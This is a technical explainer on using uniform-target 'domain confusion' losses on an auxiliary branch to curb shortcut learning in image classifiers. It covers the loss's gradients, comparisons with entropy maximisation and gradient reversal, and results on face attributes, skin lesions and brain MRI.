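# Uniform-target losses on a spurious branch, and whether they reduce shortcut learning

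## Shortcuts, branches and the loss that asks for a uniform output

Neural networks that classify images or text often reach high accuracy by relying on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer in their training data, which is called shortcut learning. One family of remedies attaches an extra classifier to the network at a point where the cue is available, then trains the network with a uniform-target loss, which pushes that classifier to give every class the same probability. *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) proposed this loss under the name "domain confusion", to make a network represent photographs from two collections alike. Others took it up against biases in face datasets, language cues in visual question answering and several other shortcuts. They hope that the network will stop using the cue once the extra classifier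 can predict nothing from it.

### Cows on grass

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of cows and camels, and in the training photographs most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. A network can get most of these right by detecting grass. Such a network will also do well on test photographs from the same source, because the same coincidence holds there, but it will fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

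*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image tagger on pictures of cows. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels concerned water, beach and the outdoors, and none named an animal. The paper also tested a standard network on pictures from wildlife cameras in fixed positions. The network misclassified 19.06% of animal pictures from camera locations it had trained on and 41.04% of those from new locations. Lighting and camera angle also differ between locations, so the background may not account for all of the increase.

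In the cow example, the background is the shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in the conditions where people will use the model. The animal's shape is a core feature, which determines or predicts the label in all the conditions of interest. If someone has also labelled every photograph "grass" or "sand", that property is a spurious attribute.

Papers define these terms slightly differently. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for the decision rule, not the feature behind it. A shortcut is a rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ systematically from it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a spurious feature as one that carries information about the label that the core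 feature lacks during training, but carries none in deployment. This definition excludes some features that a network may use as shortcuts. If the animal's shape already settles the label in every training photograph, grass adds no information, but a network may still rely on it because it is easier to detect. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reproduced such a case with two-part images. A simple handwritten digit filled the top half, a harder picture filled the bottom half, and both matched the label perfectly in training. The network relied on the digit, and its accuracy was 0% on the worst group of test images.

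The problem persists in newer architectures. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to wholly unrelated and tested 35 vision models, including transformers and models trained jointly on images and text. Accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points from the most similar pairings to the least similar. Every model showed this decline, though the trend reversed for a minority of individual backgrounds.

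### The encoder, the main head and the spurious branch

A network of this kind has an encoder and a head. The encoder turns the input into a vector of features, h, called the representation. The head, often a single linear layer, turns h into one score per class and the scores into probabilities. The cow-or-camel classifier needs only one head, its main head. A spurious branch is a second head, or a whole second path through the network, whose output should show how much one can predict from the shortcut.

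The branch commonly has one of two designs. In the first, it takes the same representation as the main head and predicts the spurious attribute, grass or sand. Tzeng and colleagues' original branch, whose classes were the two photograph collections, had this design, as did the branches attached to face classifiers in *Turning a Blind Eye* (Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker, 2018). An even output may be unattainable in this design while background and animal are still correlated. In the second, the branch predicts the target label itself, cow or camel, from a restricted view such as the photograph with the animal masked out. The restriction is essential because, if the branch had access to the entire representation, the encoder could make it give cow and camel equal probability only by discarding the animal along with the grass.

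### Softmax, entropy, cross-entropy and divergence

A head with K classes produces K raw scores z₁ to z_K, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 2.2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1, and so do logits of 5.2 and 3.

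Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is: H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when each of the K classes has probability 1/K. With natural logarithms, the maximum for two classes is 0.693, and the distribution (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.325.

Cross-entropy compares a prediction p with a target distribution q: CE(q, p) = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ. In ordinary training the target puts all the probability on the true class, so the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave that class. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of the cross-entropy that a better prediction could remove: KL(q‖p) = CE(q, p) − H(q), where H(q) is the entropy of q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q. KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) generally differ, which matters a good deal here.

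### The loss and its gradient

Write u for the uniform distribution, which gives each class 1/K. The uniform-target loss is the cross-entropy between u and the branch's output:

CE(u, p) = −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ = log K + KL(u‖p)

The second form follows because the entropy of u is log K. Since log K is constant, minimising the cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the divergence. Tzeng and colleagues wrote the cross-entropy, and Alvi and colleagues computed the divergence. Both are minimised at p = u, where the cross-entropy equals log K rather than zero.

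Training moves each logit against the gradient of the loss, so the gradient shows how hard the loss pushes. To derive it, start from a single class j. Since −log pⱼ = −zⱼ + log Σ exp(z), its derivative with respect to the logit zₖ is pₖ, minus 1 if k happens to be j. Averaging over all K choices of j gives

gradient on zₖ = pₖ − 1/K

*FlexAct* (2026), a paper on a different problem, shows in its treatment of a KL correction term that for any fixed target distribution, the gradient on the logits is the prediction minus the target. With a uniform target, training lowers the logits of classes predicted above an even share and raises those of classes below it. Because the formula contains no label, the encoder can train on photographs whose background nobody has labelled, provided that a head that can tell grass from sand already exists.

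### Entropy maximisation and gradient reversal

Two other losses aim at much the same result. Entropy maximisation turns the divergence round:

KL(p‖u) = log K − H(p), with gradient pₖ(log pₖ + H(p)) on zₖ

Its optimum is again the uniform distribution. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) derives the gradient of the entropy and compares the two directions of the divergence. It applies both to the main output of ordinary classifiers, with no branch, to curb overconfidence. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) applies KL(p‖u) to a branch that predicts a sensitive attribute.

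Gradient reversal has no uniform target. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) places a layer between the encoder and the branch. This layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the backward pass. The head therefore trains to predict the true attribute, while the encoder trains to raise the head's loss. If t is the true class, the encoder in effect minimises log pₜ, and the gradient on the true class's logit is 1 − pₜ.

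If the branch gives a photograph with a grass background probabilities of 0.9 for grass and 0.1 for sand, the uniform-target loss is ½(0.105 + 2.303) = 1.204, against a minimum of 0.693. Its gradient on the grass logit is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.40. The gradient is 0.9 × (−0.105 + 0.325), or about 0.20, for entropy maximisation, and 1 − 0.9 = 0.10 for gradient reversal with its multiplier set to one. All three methods lower the grass logit, but the gap between the uniform-target gradient and the other two widens as the branch becomes more confident.

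| Branch output (grass, sand) | Value of uniform-target loss | Gradient size: uniform target | Gradient size: entropy maximisation | Gradient size: gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.204 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | 3.454 | 0.499 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The explanation is how each loss behaves as one probability approaches zero. The uniform-target loss contains the term −½ log p(sand), which grows without limit as p(sand) shrinks. Plotted against the difference between the two logits, the loss approaches a straight line with a slope of one half, so its gradient does not vanish. Entropy cannot be negative, so KL(p‖u) cannot exceed 0.693. At (0.999, 0.001) it is already 0.685, and the curve is nearly flat. Its gradient peaks at about 0.22, when the branch gives grass a probability of roughly 0.82, then declines. The reversed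 loss, log p(grass), also flattens out as p(grass) approaches one.

This matters in practice because a head that has learned its task well makes confident predictions. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng et al., 2017) identifies this as the weakness of gradient reversal, since the head converges quickly early in training and the gradient to the encoder vanishes. A common repair trains the encoder on swapped labels, with grass labeled as sand and sand as grass. When the head predicts (0.9, 0.1), this gives a gradient of 0.90, which is larger than the uniform target's. But it also trains the encoder to produce a confidently wrong answer. The head can respond by flipping the sign of its prediction, after which the encoder and head keep reversing in response to each other. A uniform target avoids this because it favors neither label, so the head has no sign to flip.

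As the top row of the table shows, gradient reversal also pushes the output for any single photograph past uniform, towards a confident wrong answer. The gradients cancel only on average, over grass and sand photographs that share the same features. If the branch gives grass a probability of only 0.1 on a grass photograph, the reversed gradient is 0.90 and lowers that probability further. Alvi and colleagues chose the uniform target for this reason, objecting that reversal penalises correct classifications instead of rewarding uninformative ones. Roy and Boddeti add that the output with the lowest likelihood for the true class is also highly certain, so an observer could invert it to recover the attribute.

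The stronger gradient does not necessarily train the better model. *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared a uniform-target loss with gradient reversal for agents in unfamiliar visual surroundings. The uniform target closed part of the performance gap between familiar and new surroundings, but reversal was generally more effective across tasks. Reversal does not always help, however. Beery and colleagues extended a method that raises a domain classifier's loss so that it could handle their many camera locations, and they saw no improvement over the baseline.

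### Which parameters receive the gradient

The quantity pₖ − 1/K is the gradient at the branch's logits. Backpropagation, which carries gradients backwards through a network, can carry it to the head's weights, the encoder or both, and this choice determines what the loss can achieve.

A branch can learn to give a uniform output while the representation still encodes the background, as a very small network shows. Its representation is a single number, h, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The branch's grass logit is w·h, with w = 2.2, and its sand logit is fixed at zero, so it always gives the correct background a probability of 0.9. Suppose the uniform-target loss is then used to train only w. The initial gradient on w is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for a grass photograph and (−0.4) × (−1) = 0.4 for a sand photograph. Gradient descent therefore lowers w on both, until it reaches zero. The branch's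 output is then (0.5, 0.5) for every input, and the loss is at its minimum of 0.693. But h is still +1 for grass and −1 for sand, so attaching a new head with w = 2.2 immediately restores the old predictions.

A constant head outputs the uniform distribution whatever features it receives, so it minimizes the loss without the network removing any information from those features. A linear head does this when its weights are all zero and its biases are equal. The gradient that reaches the features is Wᵀ(p − u), where W is the head's weight matrix, p is its output and u is the uniform distribution. When W is zero, this gradient is zero whatever the encoder does. The head's own gradient is also zero because p equals u, so the loss alone can't move the network out of this state.

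Sending the gradient only to the encoder, with w fixed at 2.2, gives a better result in the small example. The gradient on h is then 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88 for grass and −0.88 for sand, so both values of h move towards zero and the distinction disappears. But a real representation has hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a fixed head uses only certain combinations of them. The encoder can therefore lower the loss by moving the grass information into combinations the head doesn't use. If the head and encoder both receive the gradient, either can do the shrinking, and we can't tell which from the value of the loss.

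The usual remedy is to alternate between training the head and training the encoder. First, the encoder stays fixed while the head trains on the true attribute labels with ordinary cross-entropy, so that it finds whatever grass information the representation holds. Then the head stays fixed while the encoder trains on the uniform-target loss together with the main task's loss. The head trains again to pick up any information that has moved, and the cycle repeats. Tzeng and colleagues adopted this scheme in 2015 because the two losses directly oppose each other, since the head can predict the attribute well only if the representation still contains it. In Alvi and colleagues' version, the head trains until its loss stops falling before each encoder update, and a weight α sets the strength of the uniform-target loss relative to the main task's loss.

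Alternation rules out the constant head as long as the head's own step works, since training the head to predict grass moves its weights away from zero while grass is readable. It does not guarantee that the head is good. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) still lists unequal learning speeds between the main predictor and the adversary, its name for the branch head, as a common cause of poor results. A head that lags behind, or is too simple to read a tangled encoding of the background, gives a uniform output even though the background is still encoded.

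### From a uniform output to better performance

As a cure for shortcut learning, the loss depends on a chain of five claims:

1. The branch sees the shortcut, in the sense that its input carries the cue and its output reflects it.
2. Training makes the branch's output uniform.
3. The representation therefore lacks the shortcut.
4. The main prediction therefore does not rely on the shortcut.
5. Performance therefore improves under shift, that is, when the shortcut no longer goes with the label as it did in training.

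The branch's accuracy before the uniform-target loss takes effect shows whether it can detect the shortcut. If that accuracy is at chance, the branch has nothing to unlearn, and a uniform output at the end of training would mean very little. Networks can predict an object's class from the image background at well above chance. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained networks to identify which of nine object classes had been removed from a picture. The networks were right about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Bersch and colleagues gave background-only pictures to networks trained on normal ones, and six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, out of about a thousand possible classes.

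The natural measure of uniformity is the average of KL(u‖p) over new inputs, or the average entropy compared with log K. Accuracy is a poor substitute. Roy and Boddeti give the example of two outputs over three classes, (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), where the first class is the true one. The true class has the same probability in both, but only the second output is uninformative. Averaging the probabilities over photographs before computing the entropy can also mislead, because a branch that predicts "grass" with certainty for half the photographs and "sand" with certainty for the other half has a uniform mean output.

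To find out what the representation contains, researchers use a probe. They freeze the encoder, compute the features for a set of labelled inputs and train a new classifier to predict the spurious attribute from those features. The probe's accuracy above chance measures leakage, the information about the attribute that one can still recover. The original branch head cannot serve as the probe because the encoder was trained against it. Roy and Boddeti therefore treat the branch as a stand-in for an unknown adversary and train a new adversary once the encoder is final. A probe gives only a lower limit on leakage, since a larger probe may succeed where a linear one fails.

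Reliance is how far the main prediction changes when the shortcut changes and the core feature does not. Measuring it requires intervening on the input rather than training a classifier on the features. Xiao and colleagues cut out objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. Accuracy was lower with random-class backgrounds, by 13 to 22 points for networks trained on their nine-class data and by 6 to 14 points for networks trained on the full ImageNet collection. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) measures reliance more directly, by adding a small meaningless marker to 9,000 test images and counting how often the predicted class changes. It changed 33.5% of the time in a model that had gone wrong and 1.2% of the time in its clean counterpart. Tanaka and colleagues applied the same idea outside images, to models that predict which of several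 optimisation algorithms will do best on a problem. They stretched the problem's numerical values without altering their order, which makes no difference to algorithms that only compare values. The share of variance that one model explained fell from 0.85 to 0.23, although the right answers had stayed the same.

Leakage and reliance are easy to confuse, but a representation can leak a feature that the prediction does not rely on at all. Suppose a representation has one number for the animal's shape and another for the background, and the main head gives the background number zero weight. A probe can read the background perfectly, yet changing grass to sand does not affect the prediction. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found something similar in language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on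 sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a comparable model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of that information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors, because in a further comparison, starting from random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

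Kirichenko and colleagues took networks that relied heavily on backgrounds, left the encoder untouched, and refitted only the final linear layer on a small dataset where background and label were unrelated. Reliance on the background fell sharply, even though the encoder leaked as much background information as before. *Complexity Matters* (2024) traces the improvement to the last layer's weights, which shift away from the neurons that carry the spurious feature. So a network can stop relying on a shortcut without removing it from the representation. Removing it is nearly sufficient to end that reliance, provided the main head has no other route to the input. However, a probe at chance shows only that the background can't be predicted from the features across many photographs, and changing the background of a given photograph could still change its features.

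The usual test of performance under shift divides the data into groups by label and spurious attribute, here cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) and many other works report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in whichever group fares worst. The standard Waterbirds dataset pastes land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. Its four training groups contain 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057 images, so a model can ignore the two small groups with little effect on its average training loss. Kirichenko and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% after ordinary training on data with this 95% correlation, and 91.9% when the training data were balanced. The first model reached 93.7% when the same birds were shown on plain grey, so it had learned to recognise the birds, but a conflicting background could override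 that information in its predictions.

Lower reliance on a spurious feature does not by itself bring higher accuracy, because not every model has a good core feature to fall back on. A classifier that answers "cow" to every photograph does not rely on grass at all, but it mislabels every other animal. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) divides the damage from shortcut learning into encoding the spurious feature, which it finds mostly in a network's early layers, and forgetting the core feature, which it finds mostly in the deep ones. A loss that acts only on the spurious feature does not directly address the forgetting. Reducing reliance can also lower accuracy on familiar data. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, it became far more robust to background changes but less accurate on the original pictures, where the background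 had been a useful cue.

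## Face classifiers made blind to age, gender and ancestry

The uniform-target loss began as a tool for domain adaptation, which means making a model trained on one collection of images work on another. Tzeng and colleagues used photographs of 31 kinds of office object, such as keyboards and mugs, from three sources: Amazon, a webcam and a DSLR camera. The network trained on labelled images from one source and few or no labelled images from another. A single-layer branch predicted each image's source, and the encoder was trained to make that prediction even across the sources, with a weight of 0.01 on the loss. All three sources contained the same kinds of object, so the encoder could in principle discard information about the source without losing information needed to identify the object.

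Tzeng and colleagues trained fresh probes on 160 images to distinguish Amazon pictures from webcam pictures. The probes were 99% accurate on ordinary features and 56% accurate on the adapted ones, where guessing gives 50%. Object recognition improved much less. With three labelled examples of each object from the new source, average accuracy rose from 81.5% to 82.1%. On 16 kinds of object with no labelled examples from the new source, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.8%, but only from 54.2% to 55.2% for the move from Amazon to webcam, the pair used to test the probes. Removal may not be enough, according to the paper, because making two collections look alike overall does not guarantee that the mugs in one will line up with the mugs in the other.

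### From photo collections to faces

Alvi and colleagues applied the uniform-target loss to properties of the person in a picture instead of the picture's source. They worked mainly with celebrity photographs from the film site IMDb, where women tend to be younger than men, so a network can use either age or gender as a shortcut to the other. Many labels were wrong because an actor's profile often contains pictures of co-stars. They discarded images whose labels didn't match the output of a commercial face-analysis service, which reduced the dataset from 150,000 images to 60,000 and raised a gender classifier's test accuracy from 75% to 99%.

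The network had five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, and was pretrained on face recognition. The last layer was the main head, and a secondary head for each unwanted attribute was attached at the same point. Training alternated as described above, with a weight of 0.1 on the average of the secondary heads' uniform-target losses. The team froze the convolutional layers because updating them brought no significant improvement. The uniform-target losses could therefore change only the first two fully connected layers, but all of the main head's input passed through those layers.

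Alvi and colleagues also gave rare classes more weight in the losses, which matters more for a uniform target than for ordinary training. Suppose 80% of a branch's images show men and the features carry no information about gender. A well-trained head will still output (0.8, 0.2), the best guess from the proportions alone. The uniform-target gradient on the first logit is then 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, even though there is no gender information to remove. Giving the two classes equal total weight changes the head's best guess to (0.5, 0.5), where the gradient is zero.

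### Age predictions for men and women

In the first of three experiments, the main task was predicting age, and the secondary branch predicted gender. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in every age band, and a prediction one band away from the truth counted as correct. The ordinary network tended to underestimate women's ages and overestimate men's, in line with its training data.

With the branch, the KL divergence between the ages predicted for men and for women fell from 0.049 to 0.027, and accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.1%. More than half of the original divergence remained, even though an unbiased classifier could have reached zero because the true ages in the test set have the same distribution for both genders. The measure is also coarser than a direct test of reliance, since it compares two groups and errors in opposite directions within a group can cancel out.

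### Young women and old men

For the second experiment, Alvi and colleagues built two training sets that tied age completely to gender. EB1 contained only women aged up to 30 and men over 40, and EB2 contained only older women and younger men. A gender classifier trained on EB1 scored 70% on the balanced test set. Training it with an age branch that used the uniform-target loss raised this to 86%. For EB2, the same change raised accuracy from 62% to 82%.

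The paper does not specify which images were used to train the age branch, and the interpretation of these gains depends on that. If the branch was trained only on EB1, age determined gender exactly in its data. To prevent a well-trained head from predicting age, the encoder would then have to remove gender information too, so the main loss would directly oppose the uniform-target loss. If the branch was trained on a separate set of age-labelled faces that included young men and older women, the encoder could discard age and keep gender. But the network would then have been trained on kinds of faces that were absent from the ordinary classifier's training data, although without their gender labels, and some of the gain could come from that exposure.

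It seems more likely that the branch was trained on separate data from the main task. The method section assumes a separate dataset for each secondary attribute and computes both of the branch's losses on it. Alvi and colleagues' workshop slides also mention "Age" and "Gender" subsets of the IMDb pictures, though without connecting them to this experiment. If so, age and gender were inseparable in the main task's data but not in the branch's.

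*Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reimplemented the loss on similar subsets of IMDb faces and found far smaller gains for gender. Its training objective computes the main loss and the branch loss over the same images, so the age branch probably saw only faces in which age and gender were linked. The most demanding test used the opposite subset, where that link is reversed. Accuracy there rose from 59.9% to 63.7% for the classifier trained on EB1 and fell from 57.8% to 57.3% for the one trained on EB2. On a general test set, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 85.6% for the EB1 classifier and from 69.8% to 69.9% for the EB2 classifier.

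The link between age and gender in the training data cannot be the whole explanation, because the same loss worked better when the tasks were swapped. With age as the main task and gender in the branch, accuracy on the opposite subset rose from 54.3% to 66.8% after training on EB1 and from 48.9% to 64.2% after training on EB2. On the general test set, however, the accuracy of the classifier trained on EB1 fell from 77.2% to 75.1%. Kim and colleagues suspect that removing age or gender information damages the other because the two share visual features. Their network also had a different architecture from the original and was pretrained on general images rather than faces.

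The loss did better in Kim and colleagues' experiment with animals, where the training set contained bright dogs and dark cats. On a set of dark dogs and bright cats, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 85.3% with the uniform target, 83.6% with gradient reversal and 89.4% with both. Their method, which combines gradient reversal with an entropy term, reached 90.3%. They used pixel values, divided into eight levels, as the colour labels, so the branch's target varied within each species. This made colour easier to separate from species than age was from gender with the EB1 labels.

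### What the secondary heads could still predict

In their third experiment, Alvi and colleagues removed three attributes at once. They took labels for age and gender from IMDb, for head pose from a second dataset, and for ancestry from 14,000 web images they had sorted into four broad regions of origin. Each attribute took a turn as the main task, with the other three in secondary branches. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the uniform-target loss.

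| Main task | Main accuracy | Age (chance 8) | Ancestry (chance 25) | Gender (chance 50) | Pose (chance 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 79 → 74 | – | 83 → 25 | 99 → 56 | 66 → 24 |
| Ancestry | 94 → 95 | 58 → 12 | – | 99 → 51 | 56 → 25 |
| Gender | 99 → 99 | 70 → 12 | 85 → 26 | – | 62 → 22 |
| Pose | 84 → 84 | 68 → 12 | 88 → 39 | 99 → 57 | – |

Nine of the twelve secondary accuracies ended within five points of chance. The clearest exception was ancestry in the pose model, at 39% against a chance level of 25%. Only the age model lost accuracy on its main task, dropping five points, compared with less than one when it had only gender to remove.

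These figures appear to come from the heads that trained alongside the encoder. The paper presents the table as a summary of accuracy curves recorded during training and describes no new classifier trained on the finished features. The "before" figures come from the best classifiers the team could train on an ordinary network's features. Chance accuracy from a co-trained head is weaker evidence that the features lack the information than chance accuracy from a new classifier would be, because the encoder trained against that head.

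The difference may be small here if the algorithm ran as written. Each secondary head is a single linear layer, and training such a layer on fixed features is a convex problem, so it has no inferior local minima. A head trained until its loss stops falling is therefore as good as a fresh linear probe trained on the same images. But the encoder changes again after the head's last update, so the head may be out of date when someone measures it. Shortcut remedies in general risk leaving an attribute readable. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, found that fresh probes could still read the spurious attribute in networks that other methods had made more robust.

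Alvi and colleagues define the loss on web images from the secondary dataset. An encoder could hide ancestry in those images and still reveal it in the differently framed pictures used to learn pose, which the table also does not rule out. Testing for this would require ancestry labels on the pose images.

### Ink marks, rulers and cameras in skin images

Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious lesion or lay a ruler beside it, and a classifier can learn to treat either as a sign of cancer. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) tested whether Alvi and colleagues' method would prevent this. They exaggerated the problem by removing images of ink-marked benign lesions from the training set and adding many altered copies of ink-marked malignant ones, then built a similar set for rulers. Every ink-marked lesion in the first set was malignant, but unmarked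 lesions could be benign or malignant, so unlike in EB1, the attribute and the target were not interchangeable.

The test showed each of 130 lesions with and without the mark or ruler, so it directly measures how much the model relies on that mark or ruler. The scores are AUCs averaged over six training runs. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

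| Training method | Without ink | With ink | Without ruler | With ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Uniform target | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Uniform target with gradient reversal | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

The uniform target worked well against rulers, cutting the drop in AUC from 0.168 to 0.054. It did almost nothing against ink, where the drop went from 0.088 to 0.081 and the gain on marked lesions was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. With a fixed decision threshold, accuracy on marked lesions fell slightly, from 85.3% to 83.6%. Adding gradient reversal helped in both cases. Kim and colleagues' method was the best of the three against ink and the worst against rulers, and the paper leaves the reason for this difference to future work.

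A further experiment removed information about the camera, with image size as a stand-in, and tested five network architectures on five sets of skin images. The uniform target improved on ordinary training in 18 of the 25 comparisons, the hybrid in 16 and Kim and colleagues' method in 10. Some of the uniform target's gains were large, such as a rise in AUC from 0.768 to 0.857 on pictures from a Korean hospital. But with the ResNet-101 architecture, it lowered the score on all five test sets, by 0.011 to 0.087. Small differences are weak evidence, because the paper reports what appears to be the same configuration of Kim and colleagues' method twice, with scores up to 0.028 apart.

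Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei did not probe their features for ink, rulers or camera type. Their results therefore show that the loss can reduce reliance on these attributes and improve performance on new data, but not that it did so by removing information about them from the features.

### Scanner identity in brain images

In *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation*, Preložnik and Špiclin (2026) returned to the original problem of making images from different sources look alike. They trained a network to outline lesions in brain MRI scans, using 20 scans from each of two scanners, and also tested it on scans from other scanners. Other researchers had tried to remove scanner information at the network's deepest layer, with little success, so Preložnik and Špiclin attached a scanner classifier to each of the encoder's six stages.

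Their loss measures the divergence from the classifier's output to the uniform distribution, KL(p‖u), so it is entropy maximisation in the terms used above. Applying it continuously harmed the segmentation, so they let each classifier train normally and switched on its confusion loss only after its accuracy had stayed above chance by a set margin for several consecutive steps. They also put equal numbers of scans from each scanner in every batch because unequal numbers hindered the removal, as expected from the 80% example.

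The resulting system found more lesions with fewer false detections than the five models and strategies in the comparison. The paper assumes that the encoder has suppressed scanner information once the classifiers' predictions become uninformative. The encoder trains against six classifiers, more than Alvi and colleagues' encoder did, but all six still train at the same time as the encoder.

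## The maximum-entropy game between encoder and attribute classifier

Roy and Boddeti analysed mathematically how the contest between an encoder and an attribute head should end. They wanted to protect privacy. For example, a door-access system that stores features of a person's face may also store their age without consent. Their method, Maximum Entropy Adversarial Representation Learning (MaxEnt-ARL), uses entropy maximisation instead of the uniform-target loss. Because both losses have the same optimum, most of the analysis applies to either.

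### The players and their objectives

In this game the main head is called the target predictor, T, and the branch head the discriminator, D. From the representation h of an input x, T predicts the target label t and D predicts the attribute s. Their outputs are q_T(t|h) and q_D(s|h). The game has three objectives:

- V₁ = KL(p(s|x) ‖ q_D(s|h)), which the discriminator minimises
- V₂ = KL(p(t|x) ‖ q_T(t|h)), which the predictor and encoder minimise
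- V₃ = KL(q_D(s|h) ‖ u), which only the encoder minimises

With ordinary labels, V₁ and V₂ are the usual cross-entropies. The encoder's full objective is V₂ + αV₃, where α sets how strongly the encoder is penalized for revealing the attribute.

*Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier game with the same players but no V₃. The encoder instead uses gradient reversal to minimise the likelihood that the discriminator assigns to the true attribute. Roy and Boddeti object that likelihood ignores how the remaining probability is spread. In their three-class example, the outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) have the same likelihood, but their entropies are 1.01 and 1.10 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms).

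### What the best discriminator does

Roy and Boddeti prove that, for a fixed encoder, the best discriminator outputs p(s|h), the true proportion of each attribute value s among inputs with representation h. If 70% of the photographs with the same representation contain grass, a discriminator that assigns grass a probability of q has an average cross-entropy of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q) on those photographs, which is lowest at q = 0.7.

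Xie and colleagues had proved the same result for their game. They then substituted the best discriminator into the encoder's objective and obtained H(t|h) − γH(s|h), where γ plays the role of α. The encoder should therefore leave little uncertainty about the target and much about the attribute. Substituting the best discriminator into V₃ gives log K − H(s|h), which differs from the attribute term −H(s|h) only by a constant. The same encoders are therefore best in both games when the discriminator is perfect. The three-class example compares likelihoods for a single input, but the likelihood loss averages over all inputs with the same features, and that average does reflect the difference. Any advantage of entropy must come from imperfect discriminators or from how training proceeds.

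### When the best output is uniform

Roy and Boddeti state in a corollary that if s and t are independent, the best encoder makes the discriminator's output uniform. They prove this by minimising V₃ over the output probabilities, which gives 1/K for each. But the proof treats those probabilities as freely chosen, whereas the theorem ties them to the data. Averaged over all inputs, p(s|h) must equal p(s), the attribute's proportions in the dataset. The output can therefore be uniform for every input only if the attribute is also balanced.

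In the earlier example with 80% men, V₃ cannot fall below 0.19 nats unless the losses weight the two classes equally. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tries to make people's race undetectable in the internal features of a language model that writes summaries. It pairs every ordinary training batch with one that contains five racial categories in equal numbers. But equal numbers would not remove a correlation between race and the information a summary needs.

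### When the attribute goes with the target

A shortcut violates the independence condition by definition. Roy and Boddeti acknowledge that the encoder's two aims then conflict and that α sets the trade-off between them. Xie and colleagues call this a "competing equilibrium" and contrast it with the "win-win equilibrium" that is possible when the attribute is irrelevant to the task.

Suppose a training set contains 450 cows on grass, 50 cows on sand, 50 camels on grass and 450 camels on sand. If the encoder keeps only the species, the discriminator can still predict that a cow's background is probably grass, and its best output for a cow is (0.9, 0.1). The uniform-target loss is then 1.204 nats, which is 0.51 above its minimum, and V₃ is 0.37 nats above its minimum of zero. Both losses are convex, so any extra background information in the representation can only raise their averages. These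 values are therefore the lowest averages the two losses can reach while the representation fully reveals the species.

To reduce the uniform-target loss further, the encoder has to discard information about the animal. If it discards enough that the predictor can be only 90% sure of the species, the discriminator's confidence falls to 0.82 and the excess loss to 0.26 nats. At 75% certainty, the excess is 0.09 nats. The gradient at the discriminator's output is the same whether its 90% confidence is based on the grass or on the cow, so the loss can make the encoder discard the core feature as readily as the shortcut.

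Requiring a uniform output would greatly reduce accuracy in this example. For its predictions to reveal nothing about the background, the classifier must answer "cow" equally often on grass and on sand. Out of 100 grass photographs, 90 show cows. If the classifier answers "cow" for 50 of them, it can get at most 50 cows and 10 camels right. The same limit applies on sand, so accuracy cannot exceed 60%, and other equal rates do no better. To reach 60% this way, the classifier must mislabel 40 of the 90 cows on grass as camels while recognising every cow on sand. Its predictions are then statistically independent of the background across the dataset, even though its answer for a particular cow still depends on the background.

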